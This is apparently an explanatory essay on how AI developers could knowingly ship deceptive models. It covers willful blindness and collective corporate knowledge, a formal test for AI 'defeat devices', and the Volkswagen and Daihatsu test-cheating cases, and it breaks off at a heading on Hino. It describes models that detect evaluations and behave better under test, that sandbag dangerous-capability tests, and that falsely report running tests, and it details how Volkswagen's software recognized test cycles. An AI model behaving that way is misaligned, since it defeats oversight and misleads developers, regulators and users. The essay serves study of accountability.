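# How AI companies could come to ship deceptive systems knowingly, and what might stop them

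## What it means to ship deceptive behavior knowingly

A company knowingly ships deceptive behavior when it releases a product that reliably gives testers, regulators or users a false belief about the product or the world, and people inside the company know this or have deliberately avoided finding out. The practice is older than artificial intelligence (AI). Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test ran. Somebody had to write that software, but an AI developer can end up with a deceptive product that nobody designed to deceive, and then has to decide what to do about it.

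These products are mostly large language models, programs that generate text and computer code and can carry out tasks on a computer. Developers produce a model's behavior through training rather than writing it line by line. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts a huge number of numerical parameters until the model's outputs score well against examples or ratings. Developers then steer the finished model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. They test the model with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. At release they publish a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, known faults and safeguards.

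### False claims, misleading products and deceived developers

Suppose a company's model refuses 98% of harmful requests in the company's tests but only 80% in ordinary use. If the system card gives 98% as the figure for ordinary use, it contains a false claim about the product, even if the model itself has misled no one. Whether the claim was knowingly false depends on what the people who wrote the card knew.

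A product can also mislead people directly. A coding assistant that reports passing tests it never ran misleads customers even if the company's advertising is accurate. A model can deceive its own developer too, for instance by deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous skills so that it seems harmless. If staff discover this and still release the model with a system card that reports no problem, the company is making a false claim about a product it knows to be misleading.

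California has written part of this distinction into law. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) prohibits developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A separate provision gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report to the state if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In both provisions, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so the coding assistant with its imaginary tests falls far below the threshold.

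Whether a model can intend to mislead is disputed, and researchers often work around the question. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects. A system deceives when it sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief at odds with the system's own and acts reasonably on it, and that action benefits or could benefit the system. This excludes hallucination, because a model that invents a court case out of ignorance gains nothing from the reader's mistake. The distinction matters less for a company's liability, since a developer that knows how often its model invents court cases and still advertises it as accurate has made a false claim.

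### From intent to negligence

Lawyers distinguish between degrees of knowledge, and the outcome of a case often depends on which one applies. These degrees would apply to a release manager at the invented company as follows.

| Degree | State of mind | The release manager |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Means to create the false belief or to break the law | Publishes the 98% so that regulators will take it for ordinary use |
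| Actual knowledge | Is aware of the fact | Has read the 80% figure and ships anyway |
| Willful blindness | Thinks the fact highly probable and acts to avoid learning it | Suspects the gap and cancels the comparison that would confirm it |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead | Knows that models can behave differently under test, and ships without checking |
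| Negligence | Should have known of the risk but did not | Never thought about it, though a careful manager would have |

The line between willful blindness and recklessness probably matters most for a release decision, because many courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. A leading US case on willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced by FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB in a market where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer infringed any patent, but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's. The attorney found no problem. The US Supreme Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known of SEB's patent.

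The Court required both that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and that the defendant take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. It rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The case was a civil patent suit, but the justices took the doctrine from criminal law. Under that standard, a manager who never asks is reckless at most. A manager who cancels the measurement, or hires an outside tester and withholds the fact that would make the test informative, is acting much more like Pentalpha.

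### How a company can know what no employee knows

In another version of this example, the knowledge is split among employees of the invented company. A tester knows that the model refused 98% of test requests. An engineer who watches customer traffic knows the 80% figure but has never seen the tests. A policy officer who has seen only the tests signs a statement telling a regulator that they represent ordinary use. The statement is false, but nobody at the company knows that.

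American courts start from *respondeat superior*, the rule that a company is liable for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that prosecutors in a criminal case must therefore find at least one employee who meets every element of the offense, including the required state of mind. If a policy officer signs a false statement without knowing it is false, and the engineer who knows the truth signs nothing, the company may escape criminal liability.

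The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known attempt to hold a company responsible for knowledge that is split among its employees. A customer had made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each, every time by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had filed none of the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The jury convicted the bank and acquitted two former head tellers. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide knowledge among their staff.

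Pooling employees' knowledge may establish less than it appears to. In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, the legal scholar Diamantis imagines a bank teller who knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, a teller at another branch who knows that the same customer withdrew another $5,500, and a third employee who knows that the bank must report anything over $10,000. Strict pooling credits the bank with those three facts but not with the conclusion that follows from them, because somebody still has to draw it. Yet if courts credit a company with every conclusion that follows from its employees' knowledge, they treat it as logically omniscient. Diamantis proposes that courts ask how much it would have cost the company to bring the facts together, and whether comparable companies run systems that do so. For an AI developer that already logs both test results and customer traffic, comparing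 two refusal rates would presumably cost little.

Pooling what different employees knew can establish a company's knowledge more easily than its intent. Nyquist and colleagues find that courts have generally refused to infer a guilty mind by combining several employees' innocent states of mind. They read the Bank of New England conviction as resting on one head teller who, a colleague testified, skipped a report because the man withdrawing the money was "a good customer". The opinion supports a somewhat broader reading, because the First Circuit also accepted that the staff's failure even to ask about such odd withdrawals could amount to flagrant indifference by the bank.

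*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay from the University of Chicago's law review, describes an obvious abuse, in which managers deliberately divide employees into units so that no individual ever has the full picture. Courts are reluctant to reward that, according to Nyquist and colleagues. So the invented company has a fair defense to a crime of intent if its tester and its engineer happened never to speak, but a poor one if somebody kept them apart on purpose.

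### Ferrara's test for a defeat device

Who knew is one question. Whether the product was deceptive at all is another, and Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, offers a formal test for it, with a name borrowed from vehicle-emissions law. Take a model M, the inputs it meets in evaluation, the inputs it meets in deployment (that is, in ordinary use), and a score φ that expresses the stated pass criterion of the evaluation. The model contains a defeat device if some measurable property of the input, π, satisfies three conditions:

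- **Discriminator.** The property turns up at different rates in tests and in use, P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π), so it can serve to tell them apart.
- **Concealed swap.** The model's outputs differ systematically with the property, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operators declare that π triggers the change.
- **Gap.** The average score is higher in tests than in use by at least some positive margin Δ:

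E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0

In the invented case, φ is 1 when the model refuses a harmful request and 0 when it complies, and π is the property "looks like a test". Suppose the model refuses 98% of harmful requests that look like tests and 80% of those that don't. If every test request looks like a test and no real one does, the gap between the refusal rates in testing and in real use is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. In practice, some test requests don't look like tests and some real ones do. If 90% of test requests and 10% of real ones look like tests, the average refusal rates become 0.962 and 0.818, and the gap falls to 0.144, which is 0.18 × (0.9 − 0.1). Making test requests harder to tell from real ones shrinks the gap further and brings the measured refusal rate closer to the rate in real use.

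A model without a discriminator doesn't react to whether a request looks like a test. It might still refuse 98% of harmful requests in tests but only 80% from customers, because many real requests come in languages it handles badly. Ferrara classes this as incidental distribution shift, an ordinary weakness on unfamiliar input. A company could also keep the discriminator and state in its system card that requests bearing a tester's label switch the model into a stricter mode, and that customers get the 80% version. The gap would remain, but nothing would be concealed. In a third case, the swap is hidden but there is no gap, because the model answers testers in formal prose and customers in slang while refusing 98% of harmful requests from both. As measured by a refusal test, that model has no defeat device.

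The language case shows that the formula, read literally, is too broad. "Written in Portuguese" is a measurable property of a request. It may be more common in use than in tests, the model's behavior depends on it, and nobody declared it, so a model that is merely weak in Portuguese would count as having a defeat device. Whenever the two averages differ, some property will separate the easy requests from the hard ones and satisfy the first half of the definition. Ferrara excludes such cases in the surrounding text by requiring the discriminator to detect an evaluation context, and the definition needs that requirement to work.

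The definition also requires care about what φ measures. The stated criterion is what the test scores, here the refusal rate on a list of requests. The intended criterion is what the test is for, here an accurate picture of how the model treats people who mean harm. A defeat device meets the stated criterion but not the intended one. This distinction lets the definition cover sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Suppose a developer will not release any model that answers more than 30% of the questions on a weapons benchmark, and a model capable of answering 70% answers 20% when it detects the test. If φ is the raw score, the model does worse in tests than in use, so the gap is negative. If φ is the stated pass criterion, answering no more than 30%, the model passes in tests and would fail in use, so the gap is as large as it can be.

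### Engineered and emergent deception

A defeat device is engineered if people deliberately put it there. Ferrara's standard example is Meta, which submitted an experimental Llama 4 variant to a public leaderboard in 2025 while releasing a different model to the public. A device is emergent if it arises from training without anyone designing it. The proposed mechanism is selection. Training strengthens whatever scores well under evaluation, and a model whose behavior depends on signs of evaluation can outscore one whose behavior does not, so training may reinforce that dependence.

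The line between engineered and emergent deception is blurry. Ferrara calls emergence weak when conditions set by the operator, such as training on material that resembles a benchmark, helped produce the deceptive behavior, and strong when the operator set no conditions aimed at it. Ferrara classifies benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and inflate the score, as engineered but "incidental". Of thirty documented cases in the paper, nineteen count as emergent and eleven as engineered. Those figures provide little evidence of how common each origin is, because Ferrara chose the cases to fill out a classification grid.

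### A definition without intent

Ferrara deliberately leaves out intent because outsiders can vary a model's inputs and record its outputs but cannot test motives that way, and because a purely behavioral test covers both engineered and emergent devices. Emissions law offers a precedent. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a defeat device in *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* as one that makes emission controls less effective under conditions reasonably expected in normal driving, unless the official test substantially includes those conditions. Under that wording, a regulator does not have to prove a motive, or even that the device detected a test.

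The drawback of this definition is that it ignores what a company knew. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell identical models with the same gap of 0.18. Alder's engineers built the swap, Birch's found it after training and kept quiet, and Cedar's never looked. All three models contain a defeat device, because "concealed" in the definition means only that nobody declared the trigger, which is true of Cedar too because it never found the trigger. A fraud prosecutor would see three different cases, because fraud requires an intent to deceive. The case against Alder would be the easiest to make. Birch's exposure would depend on what it told customers and regulators after it found the swap. Cedar has a faulty product and may have been negligent, though a Cedar manager who suspected the swap and blocked a search for it would count as knowing.

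Ferrara acknowledges that existing rules on operators' culpability would have to be extended to cover devices no operator installed, and leaves the question open. The definition is best used to settle whether a product behaves deceptively. Showing that a company shipped that behavior knowingly requires evidence of what its people measured, what they read, and what they decided not to measure. If the deception was engineered, somebody knew from the first day. If it was emergent, the date of discovery matters most, because a company that ships the product after that date is choosing to ship what had until then been an unrecognized defect.

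### Sowing doubt and exploiting trust

A company that knows about a problem can hide it in different ways, depending on who has the evidence. When outsiders have it, the company can create doubt by disputing their findings. Tobacco companies did this for decades. After independent researchers linked smoking to cancer, the industry set up its own research committee and attacked the studies. When only the company has the evidence, people rely on its account, and it can exploit that trust by concealing, falsifying or blurring what it knows. Merrill Lynch told investors, who did not have the results of its internal checks, that the mortgages behind its securities were sound. According to the US Justice Department in 2014, those checks had found material defects in as many as 55% of the loans in a single pool.

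Sowing doubt creates a public dispute, which more independent research helps to settle. Exploited trust can go unnoticed for years, and outside research does little good until somebody gets access to the company's own records. A defeat device turns the first situation into the second by corrupting independent tests. Emissions regulators had their own instruments, but Volkswagen's software made those instruments show the results the company wanted.

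AI developers work under both conditions at once. Anyone with access to a released model can send it test requests and estimate the first term of Ferrara's gap. Estimating the second term, the average over ordinary use, requires a sample of real customers' requests and the model's answers, and the developer holds those logs. Others may dispute the methods of an outside researcher who publishes a suspicious test result, but no outsider can dispute the 80% figure if the company keeps it to itself.

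## Volkswagen's test-detecting software, from engine target to cover-up

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a Statement of Facts that the company accepted as true. The statement covers 2006 to 2015 and identifies the managers involved only by letter and job.

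The case concerned about 590,000 diesel cars sold in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Under federal sentencing guidelines, the criminal fine would have been at least $17 billion. Prosecutors reduced that by about a fifth for cooperation and credited Volkswagen with $11 billion that it had already agreed to pay to car owners and into a pollution fund.

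### The engine target

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants. In 1998 the United States adopted stricter NOx limits, which applied in full from model year 2007. Selling diesels in America was an important goal for Volkswagen, and its engineers began designing a two-liter engine for that market under the name US'07.

In 2006 managers in engine development realized that they could not build a diesel that both met the new NOx limit and attracted enough American buyers. The obstacle was partly commercial, because ways of cutting NOx existed but had drawbacks. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but creates more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Injecting urea into the exhaust also works, but requires a tank that takes up trunk space and has to be refilled. Volkswagen could have sold a less attractive car or stayed out of the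 market until it had a better engine, but its managers chose to use test-detecting software.

### Objections and approval

The idea came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary that already had software for running a car in two modes. On May 17, 2006, a Volkswagen engineer described the software to colleagues as "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that its purpose was to recognize and defeat an emissions test. The engineer warned that in its current form it could "absolutely not be used for US'07".

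A manager authorized the software anyway. In the fall of 2006, lower-level engineers objected, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development. At a meeting that November, they explained what the software was for. The department head told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. The team argued again at a meeting on October 5, 2007, and a new department head approved the project, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the software. Six weeks later, he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with California's governor at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

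These engineers followed standard compliance advice by complaining, but it didn't work because their complaint stopped at the person responsible for delivering the engine. There is no mention in the admitted facts of anyone in those years taking the complaint to the company's lawyers, its board or a regulator.

An outside supplier could also have refused. In November 2006 a Volkswagen employee asked an employee of IAV, a German engineering firm, to help design the software, and the IAV employee agreed. By 2008 an IAV manager knew the software's purpose, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IAV GmbH to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine in Guilty Plea*. The manager told staff to keep working and to route Volkswagen's requests about the software through him. IAV had little independence from Volkswagen. Volkswagen's plea describes a "Company A" that matches IAV, and Volkswagen owned half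 of that company and was its largest customer. IAV pleaded guilty over about 335,000 cars, and prosecutors based the $35 million fine on what the firm could afford. IAV (2018) stressed in its announcement that the department had noted the firm's minor role.

### How the software recognized a test

Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published speed profile. The main American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the profile is published, anyone can repeat the test fairly, but manufacturers also know what a car under test will be doing at every moment.

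In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the code and technical documents of the engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine, to work out how Volkswagen exploited this. Bosch made the unit and, as far as the researchers could tell, wrote all its code, which Volkswagen then adjusted by filling in values. One variable, labeled an "acoustic condition", is 1 for test mode and 0 for road mode. When the engine starts, the software sets it to 1 if air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil are within limits so wide that almost any start qualifies.

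The software then checks whether the driving rules out a test. It measures the time since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance d that the car has covered. It compares these with stored pairs of curves, each of which marks the least and the most distance a car could have covered by each moment of a particular test. At time t the car is still in test mode if at least one pair i satisfies

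d_low,i(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ d_high,i(s) for every moment s up to t

When the car goes outside a test's pair of curves, the software rules out that test. Once it has ruled out every test (later versions stored seven pairs of curves), the variable drops to 0. A car on FTP-75 averages 21.2 miles per hour, or about 3.5 miles in ten minutes. A commuter who has covered ten miles in that time cannot be driving FTP-75, though the software may still have to rule out a highway test.

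In road mode the engine used different settings for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the control software and found a potential defeat device in 406. The earliest version in which they found the time-and-distance check was dated May 2007, half a year after the meeting at which the department head gave the go-ahead.

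If Volkswagen's software mistook a test for ordinary driving, it would expose the fraud. The opposite mistake only made the car run clean for a while, so the designers made test mode the default, which later caused trouble.

### False certificates

Each model year Volkswagen needed certificates from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Its applications had to describe and justify every design element that changed the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or anything else the car could sense. Volkswagen left out the test detection. The applications also carried a signed assurance about the emission controls, given to the best of the group's "information and belief". That wording would protect an honest signer whom colleagues had misinformed, but it did not protect Volkswagen, because its managers knew that the company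 would not have received the certificates if it had disclosed the test detection.

US authorities ran their own confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to a comparison by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015). But Volkswagen had built its software to recognize the standard test cycles, so repeating them could only reproduce the false result.

### Breakdowns on the road

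Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could bear for long. In July 2012 they explained the problem, and the software behind it, to the latest head of engine development and, separately, to a quality manager. The quality manager worked outside the engine department and was responsible for product safety, so Volkswagen had a real chance to stop the deception. Both managers told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem.

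The engineers then fixed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognized a test. To detect tests more reliably, they added a check of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Some engineers again raised concerns, this time about the steering check, but the head of engine development approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road during routine maintenance, and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

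### The road tests of 2014

The study that exposed Volkswagen cost $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who carried it out at West Virginia University. *International regime complexes and corporate crime* (Braun and Van Erp, 2021) explains that the ICCT commissioned the study to help it argue for tougher testing in Europe, rather than to catch a cheat. It hoped to show that strict American rules produced cleaner cars on the road.

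*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars driven on five routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both passed on CARB's dynamometer, where the worse car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometer, half the limit. Its road emissions were therefore roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory emissions. The third car, from a different manufacturer, met the limit on every kind of route except hilly rural roads.

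The study named no manufacturer, and its conclusions covered only the three cars tested. In WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), the university later confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens.

Others could have found the software earlier. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre already suspected that defeat devices explained part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but its representatives later told the European Parliament that investigating illegal software would have exceeded their mandate.

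### Appearing to cooperate

Volkswagen could still have confessed when its employees learned of the results in March 2014. On April 28 an internal task force told the quality manager what discovery might cost, including fines for every car. Senior managers decided to hide the software from regulators while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year Volkswagen offered CARB repairs without disclosing the cause, and blamed the results on driving patterns and technical faults.

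CARB kept asking more specific questions and ran further tests, but it still depended heavily on what the company told it. On March 24, 2015, Audi employees assured CARB that their three-liter diesel did not have the two-liter engine's problem, and CARB approved the model the next day. The three-liter engine also had a defeat device, which injected less urea on the road so that the urea tank could stay small.

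The regulators' real leverage was their power to withhold the certificate for the 2016 models, and they threatened to use it. On August 18, 2015, managers approved a script for continuing the concealment at the next day's meeting with CARB. Against instructions, one employee told CARB that some of the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on September 3, through a manager who pretended not to have known about it. The EPA announced the violation on September 18.

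We can't know whether that employee would have spoken without the threat to the certificates. But in nine years of internal objections, the employee's is the only one in the Statement of Facts that reached a regulator.

### The deleted documents

Shortly before the confession, Volkswagen's American lawyers prepared a hold notice, an order to preserve documents that a court might need. An in-house attorney in Germany told engineers that the hold was coming and that they should "check" their documents. Several understood this as advice to delete documents before the hold took effect. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked their counterparts at Company A to do the same. The hold failed to prevent this because employees heard about it several days before it applied to them. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions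 to prosecutors.

### How high the knowledge went

Volkswagen's own admissions describe six supervisors who knew of the cheating, including four people who headed engine development at different times. One of these later led a group of about 10,000 employees. The admissions contradict Volkswagen's US chief executive, Michael Horn, who blamed "a couple of software engineers" when the scandal broke, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*.

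The admissions reveal much less about the top of the company. They define "supervisors" as senior employees below the Management Board of Volkswagen AG, and they do not state that anyone on that board knew of the deception. In a criminal complaint against one manager, the FBI alleged that executive management heard about the issue in July 2015 and authorized continued concealment. Volkswagen's Statement of Facts records a briefing on July 27, 2015, but describes the audience as supervisors and mentions no such authorization.

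Both sides negotiated that document, and by its own terms it leaves out some of what they knew, so the absence of board members from it is weak evidence that none were involved. The sentencing calculation assumed that someone among the "high-level personnel" had taken part in the offense, condoned it or been willfully ignorant of it. Volkswagen neither accepted nor contested that analysis.

Trials of individuals have not settled who was responsible for the scandal. In November 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) described the question as still unresolved. Late that month, the newspaper's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) covered a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants.

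### Lenient rules in Europe, strict rules in America

Braun and Van Erp attribute the fraud partly to the mismatch between European and American regulation. Manufacturers in Europe could choose among testing companies and laboratories and prepare cars specially for the test, and approval in one member state was valid in all. European law prohibited defeat devices from 2007 but defined the exceptions so loosely that Volkswagen later maintained its software was legal there. A company could satisfy these rules on paper without developing a cleaner engine. In their account, Volkswagen entered the American market without the technology it needed and with habits formed under regulators who seldom checked compliance.

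That helps explain why Volkswagen lacked a compliant engine in 2006, but it is a weaker explanation for the decision to cheat. Braun and Van Erp suggest that Volkswagen did not fully grasp how different the American system was, and it may well have underestimated the penalties. But the department head who told engineers not to get caught knew they had something to hide. A company can also build a defeat device without facing two sets of rules. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs in its home market that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and the tests were always run with it off. Braun and Van Erp call their study a "plausibility probe" and do not claim a full causal explanation.

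The Volkswagen case cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because they all occurred together. It also cannot show how often companies cheat when they face a target like this one. There would be no confession from a manufacturer that looked at the same limit in 2006 and decided not to sell diesels in America, or from one that cheated and escaped detection.

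## How targets and deadlines lead to the first act of cheating

Volkswagen's managers turned to cheating when they could not build the engine they wanted for the American market. Other companies have started cheating for less dramatic reasons, such as to meet a launch date, get a tax break or pass a crash test that had to succeed the first time. Criminologists, psychologists and corporate investigators have studied how such goals lead people to cheat. They explain the temptation fairly well but are much less sure why only some people give in.

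### Strain and the fraud triangle

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that crime can grow out of a mismatch between the goals a society urges on people and the legitimate means it gives them. Criminologists call the resulting pressure strain. The goal Merton had in mind was wealth, which Americans of every class learned to want but many had no lawful way to get. Most conformed anyway, some gave up on the goal, and others pursued it by illegitimate means, a response Merton called "innovation".

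Nikos Passas and other criminologists later applied strain theory to corporations. Even a company that is doing well can experience strain, because its managers can always set a target above what its staff can lawfully deliver. The company can respond honestly by delaying the product, spending more, lowering the target or leaving the market. Strain theory predicts that some companies will choose a dishonest workaround instead, but it doesn't predict which ones.

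Donald Cressey, an American criminologist, interviewed imprisoned embezzlers and published his conclusions in 1953. Auditors have since condensed them into the fraud triangle, which holds that fraud requires pressure, an opportunity and a rationalization. The pressure in Cressey's cases was a financial problem that the embezzler felt unable to share with anyone who could help. The rationalization had to come before the act, because these people did not think of themselves as criminals and needed a reason to see taking the money as acceptable.

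Because Cressey interviewed only embezzlers, he could not find out how many people had faced the same pressure and opportunity without stealing.

### Technical opacity as a fourth condition

Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik (2025), in *The AI-Fraud Diamond*, add a fourth condition for AI: technical opacity, the difficulty of working out why a system produces its outputs. They define opportunity as weak oversight, which a company could fix, but opacity would remain even in a well-governed company because nobody can fully trace the model's behavior. They imagine a hospital billing system that learns, without being told to, to exaggerate diagnoses because insurers then pay more. They call this fraud, which fits poorly with their definition of AI fraud as intentional misuse. The system's behavior is better described as emergent deception, though the hospital commits fraud if it finds out and keeps billing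 for the exaggerated diagnoses.

To test the idea, Zweers and colleagues interviewed four auditors with experience at two of the Big Four accounting firms. Two of them thought opacity was just a form of opportunity. "If a system is complex or unclear, that creates space to act unnoticed," one said. The other two leaned toward treating it as a separate risk, since the design of an AI system can hide fraud even from the company that runs it. One of the first two suggested breaking the term down into questions an auditor could ask, such as who controls the model and whether anyone can verify its results.

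Four interviews can show that auditors understand the proposal and disagree about it, but finding out whether opacity makes fraud more common would require comparing similar companies with more and less transparent systems. Zweers and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative and that nobody has tried the model in a real audit.

### What happens when people miss a goal

Experiments can isolate the effect of a goal, which interviews can't do. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make as many words as possible from seven letters. After seven such rounds, the students checked their own work with Scrabble dictionaries and reported, for each round, whether they had made at least nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets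 in separate sealed boxes, so lying looked safe. But every student had also completed a final round with a unique set of letters, so the researchers could match the two documents without learning anyone's name.

The nine-word goal was hard, set at the 90th percentile of a pilot study. Each student's overstatement score was the share of missed rounds that the student reported as successes. A student who missed the goal in six rounds but reported success in two of them scored 2/6, or 0.33.

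| Group | Goal and pay | Average valid words per round | Average overstatement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | No goal, $10 flat | 5.46 | 0.03 |
| Goal only | Nine words, $10 flat | 5.83 | 0.08 |
| Goal and reward | Nine words, $2 for each round that met the goal | 6.17 | 0.13 |

Together, the two groups with a goal averaged 0.11, significantly more than the 0.03 of the group without one. Money cannot fully explain this, because students in the middle group gained nothing by lying. Output did not differ significantly between the groups, so in this experiment the goal led to false reports without clearly increasing the number of words produced.

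The effect was especially strong among students who had just missed the goal. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected this because a small lie is easier to justify than a large one and a near miss is more painful to admit. The result complicates strain theory, because if pressure alone drove cheating, the people furthest from the goal should cheat most. The experiment also used the same goal throughout, so it shows the effect of having a hard goal but not of making it harder.

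Later experiments varied other features of the goal. Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) paid people to solve anagrams and found more false claims when pay depended on reaching a target than when people earned a fixed amount per word or competed for a bonus. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a study that linked a series of high goals to mental depletion and unethical behavior. *Motivated to disengage* argues that the desire for rewards explains only part of the effect, and examines how commitment to a goal can lead people to set aside their moral standards. *How to Set Goals That Lessen the Temptation to Cheat* (2020) summarizes an experiment with 231 students, which suggests that managers can reduce cheating by changing the type of goal rather than abandoning goals.

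### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

Researchers have had an unusually bad-tempered argument about how much of this applies to companies. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) claimed that management researchers had overstated the benefits of goals and overlooked the systematic harm they cause, including unethical behavior and neglect of anything the goal doesn't cover.

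Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, replied that their critics relied on anecdotes and had abandoned good scholarship. They could point to their 1990 review of nearly 400 studies, most of them about the benefits of specific, challenging goals. The critics responded in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) by comparing goals to a potent medication that is useful but needs careful prescription and monitoring. Latham and Locke then returned, in *Science and Ethics* (2009), to the question of what should count as evidence against using goals at all.

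The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. A goal can raise performance in most teams and still cause fraud in a few, and studies that measure only performance would not detect the fraud. Locke and Latham were right that a collection of scandals cannot show how often demanding goals lead to scandal, but corporate investigations can show how it happens.

### Daihatsu's schedule

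Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests. Its staff had cut notches into the back of the door trim on test cars so the plastic would not break into sharp edges. An outside committee then found 174 further irregularities in 25 test categories, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023).

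The Daihatsu Third-Party Committee's *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), the summary of its findings, describes how the pressure built up. Daihatsu was proud of developing cars quickly. Its schedules assumed that every stage would go smoothly, and the sales date hardly ever moved. Choosing a design that would appeal to customers often took longer than planned, and engineering problems caused further delays. This left less time for the last stage, certification, which colleagues took for granted that a car would pass. Because crash tests destroy the car, Daihatsu also limited the number of test cars to save money. The committee's chair described the mindset to reporters as "No failure can be forgiven" (quoted by Osaki in *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*).

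The cheating was often mundane. In one airbag test, the control unit that should have detected the collision was not ready, so staff fired the airbags with a timer. In a headrest test, they had results only for the passenger seat and reported them as the driver's. In a pedestrian-safety test, the car passed even though the impact was faster than the rules allowed, which made the test harder. An employee still changed the recorded speed to avoid explaining it to the examiners.

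Most of the falsified results probably didn't conceal a substandard car. MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), a notice from Japan's transport ministry, covers 142 of the acts. Daihatsu had by then checked them all and confirmed that in 141 the vehicles met the standards or the reported values were valid. The other was still under investigation. Its staff usually lacked the time for a proper test, and they could easily rationalize the cheating by telling themselves that the car was safe and only the paperwork was wrong.

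The way Daihatsu organized the work created the opportunity to cheat. From 2013, a single department ran many of the crash tests, wrote up the results and prepared the certification documents, and nobody outside the department checked them. The committee called the workplace a "black box". No AI was involved, so the case supports the auditors who see opacity as a familiar kind of opportunity.

The committee described those involved as ordinary employees driven into a corner, and blamed executives who had pushed for speed without considering that it might lead to fraud. With a few exceptions, it found no involvement above group leader. Executives had been warned about the schedule, but not about fraud. After a series of faulty applications in 2019 and 2020, two departments told a meeting attended by top management that test cars could fully match production cars only if development took longer.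 Management added two weeks and kept the existing process.

The committee found more irregularities from 2014 onward and linked them to the push for faster development. Toyota also acknowledged that it had been taking more models from other manufacturers since 2013 and may have overburdened Daihatsu. The timing fits the committee's explanation, but recent misconduct is also easier to find than misconduct from the 1990s, because fewer records and witnesses survive from that period.

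### Hino's fuel target

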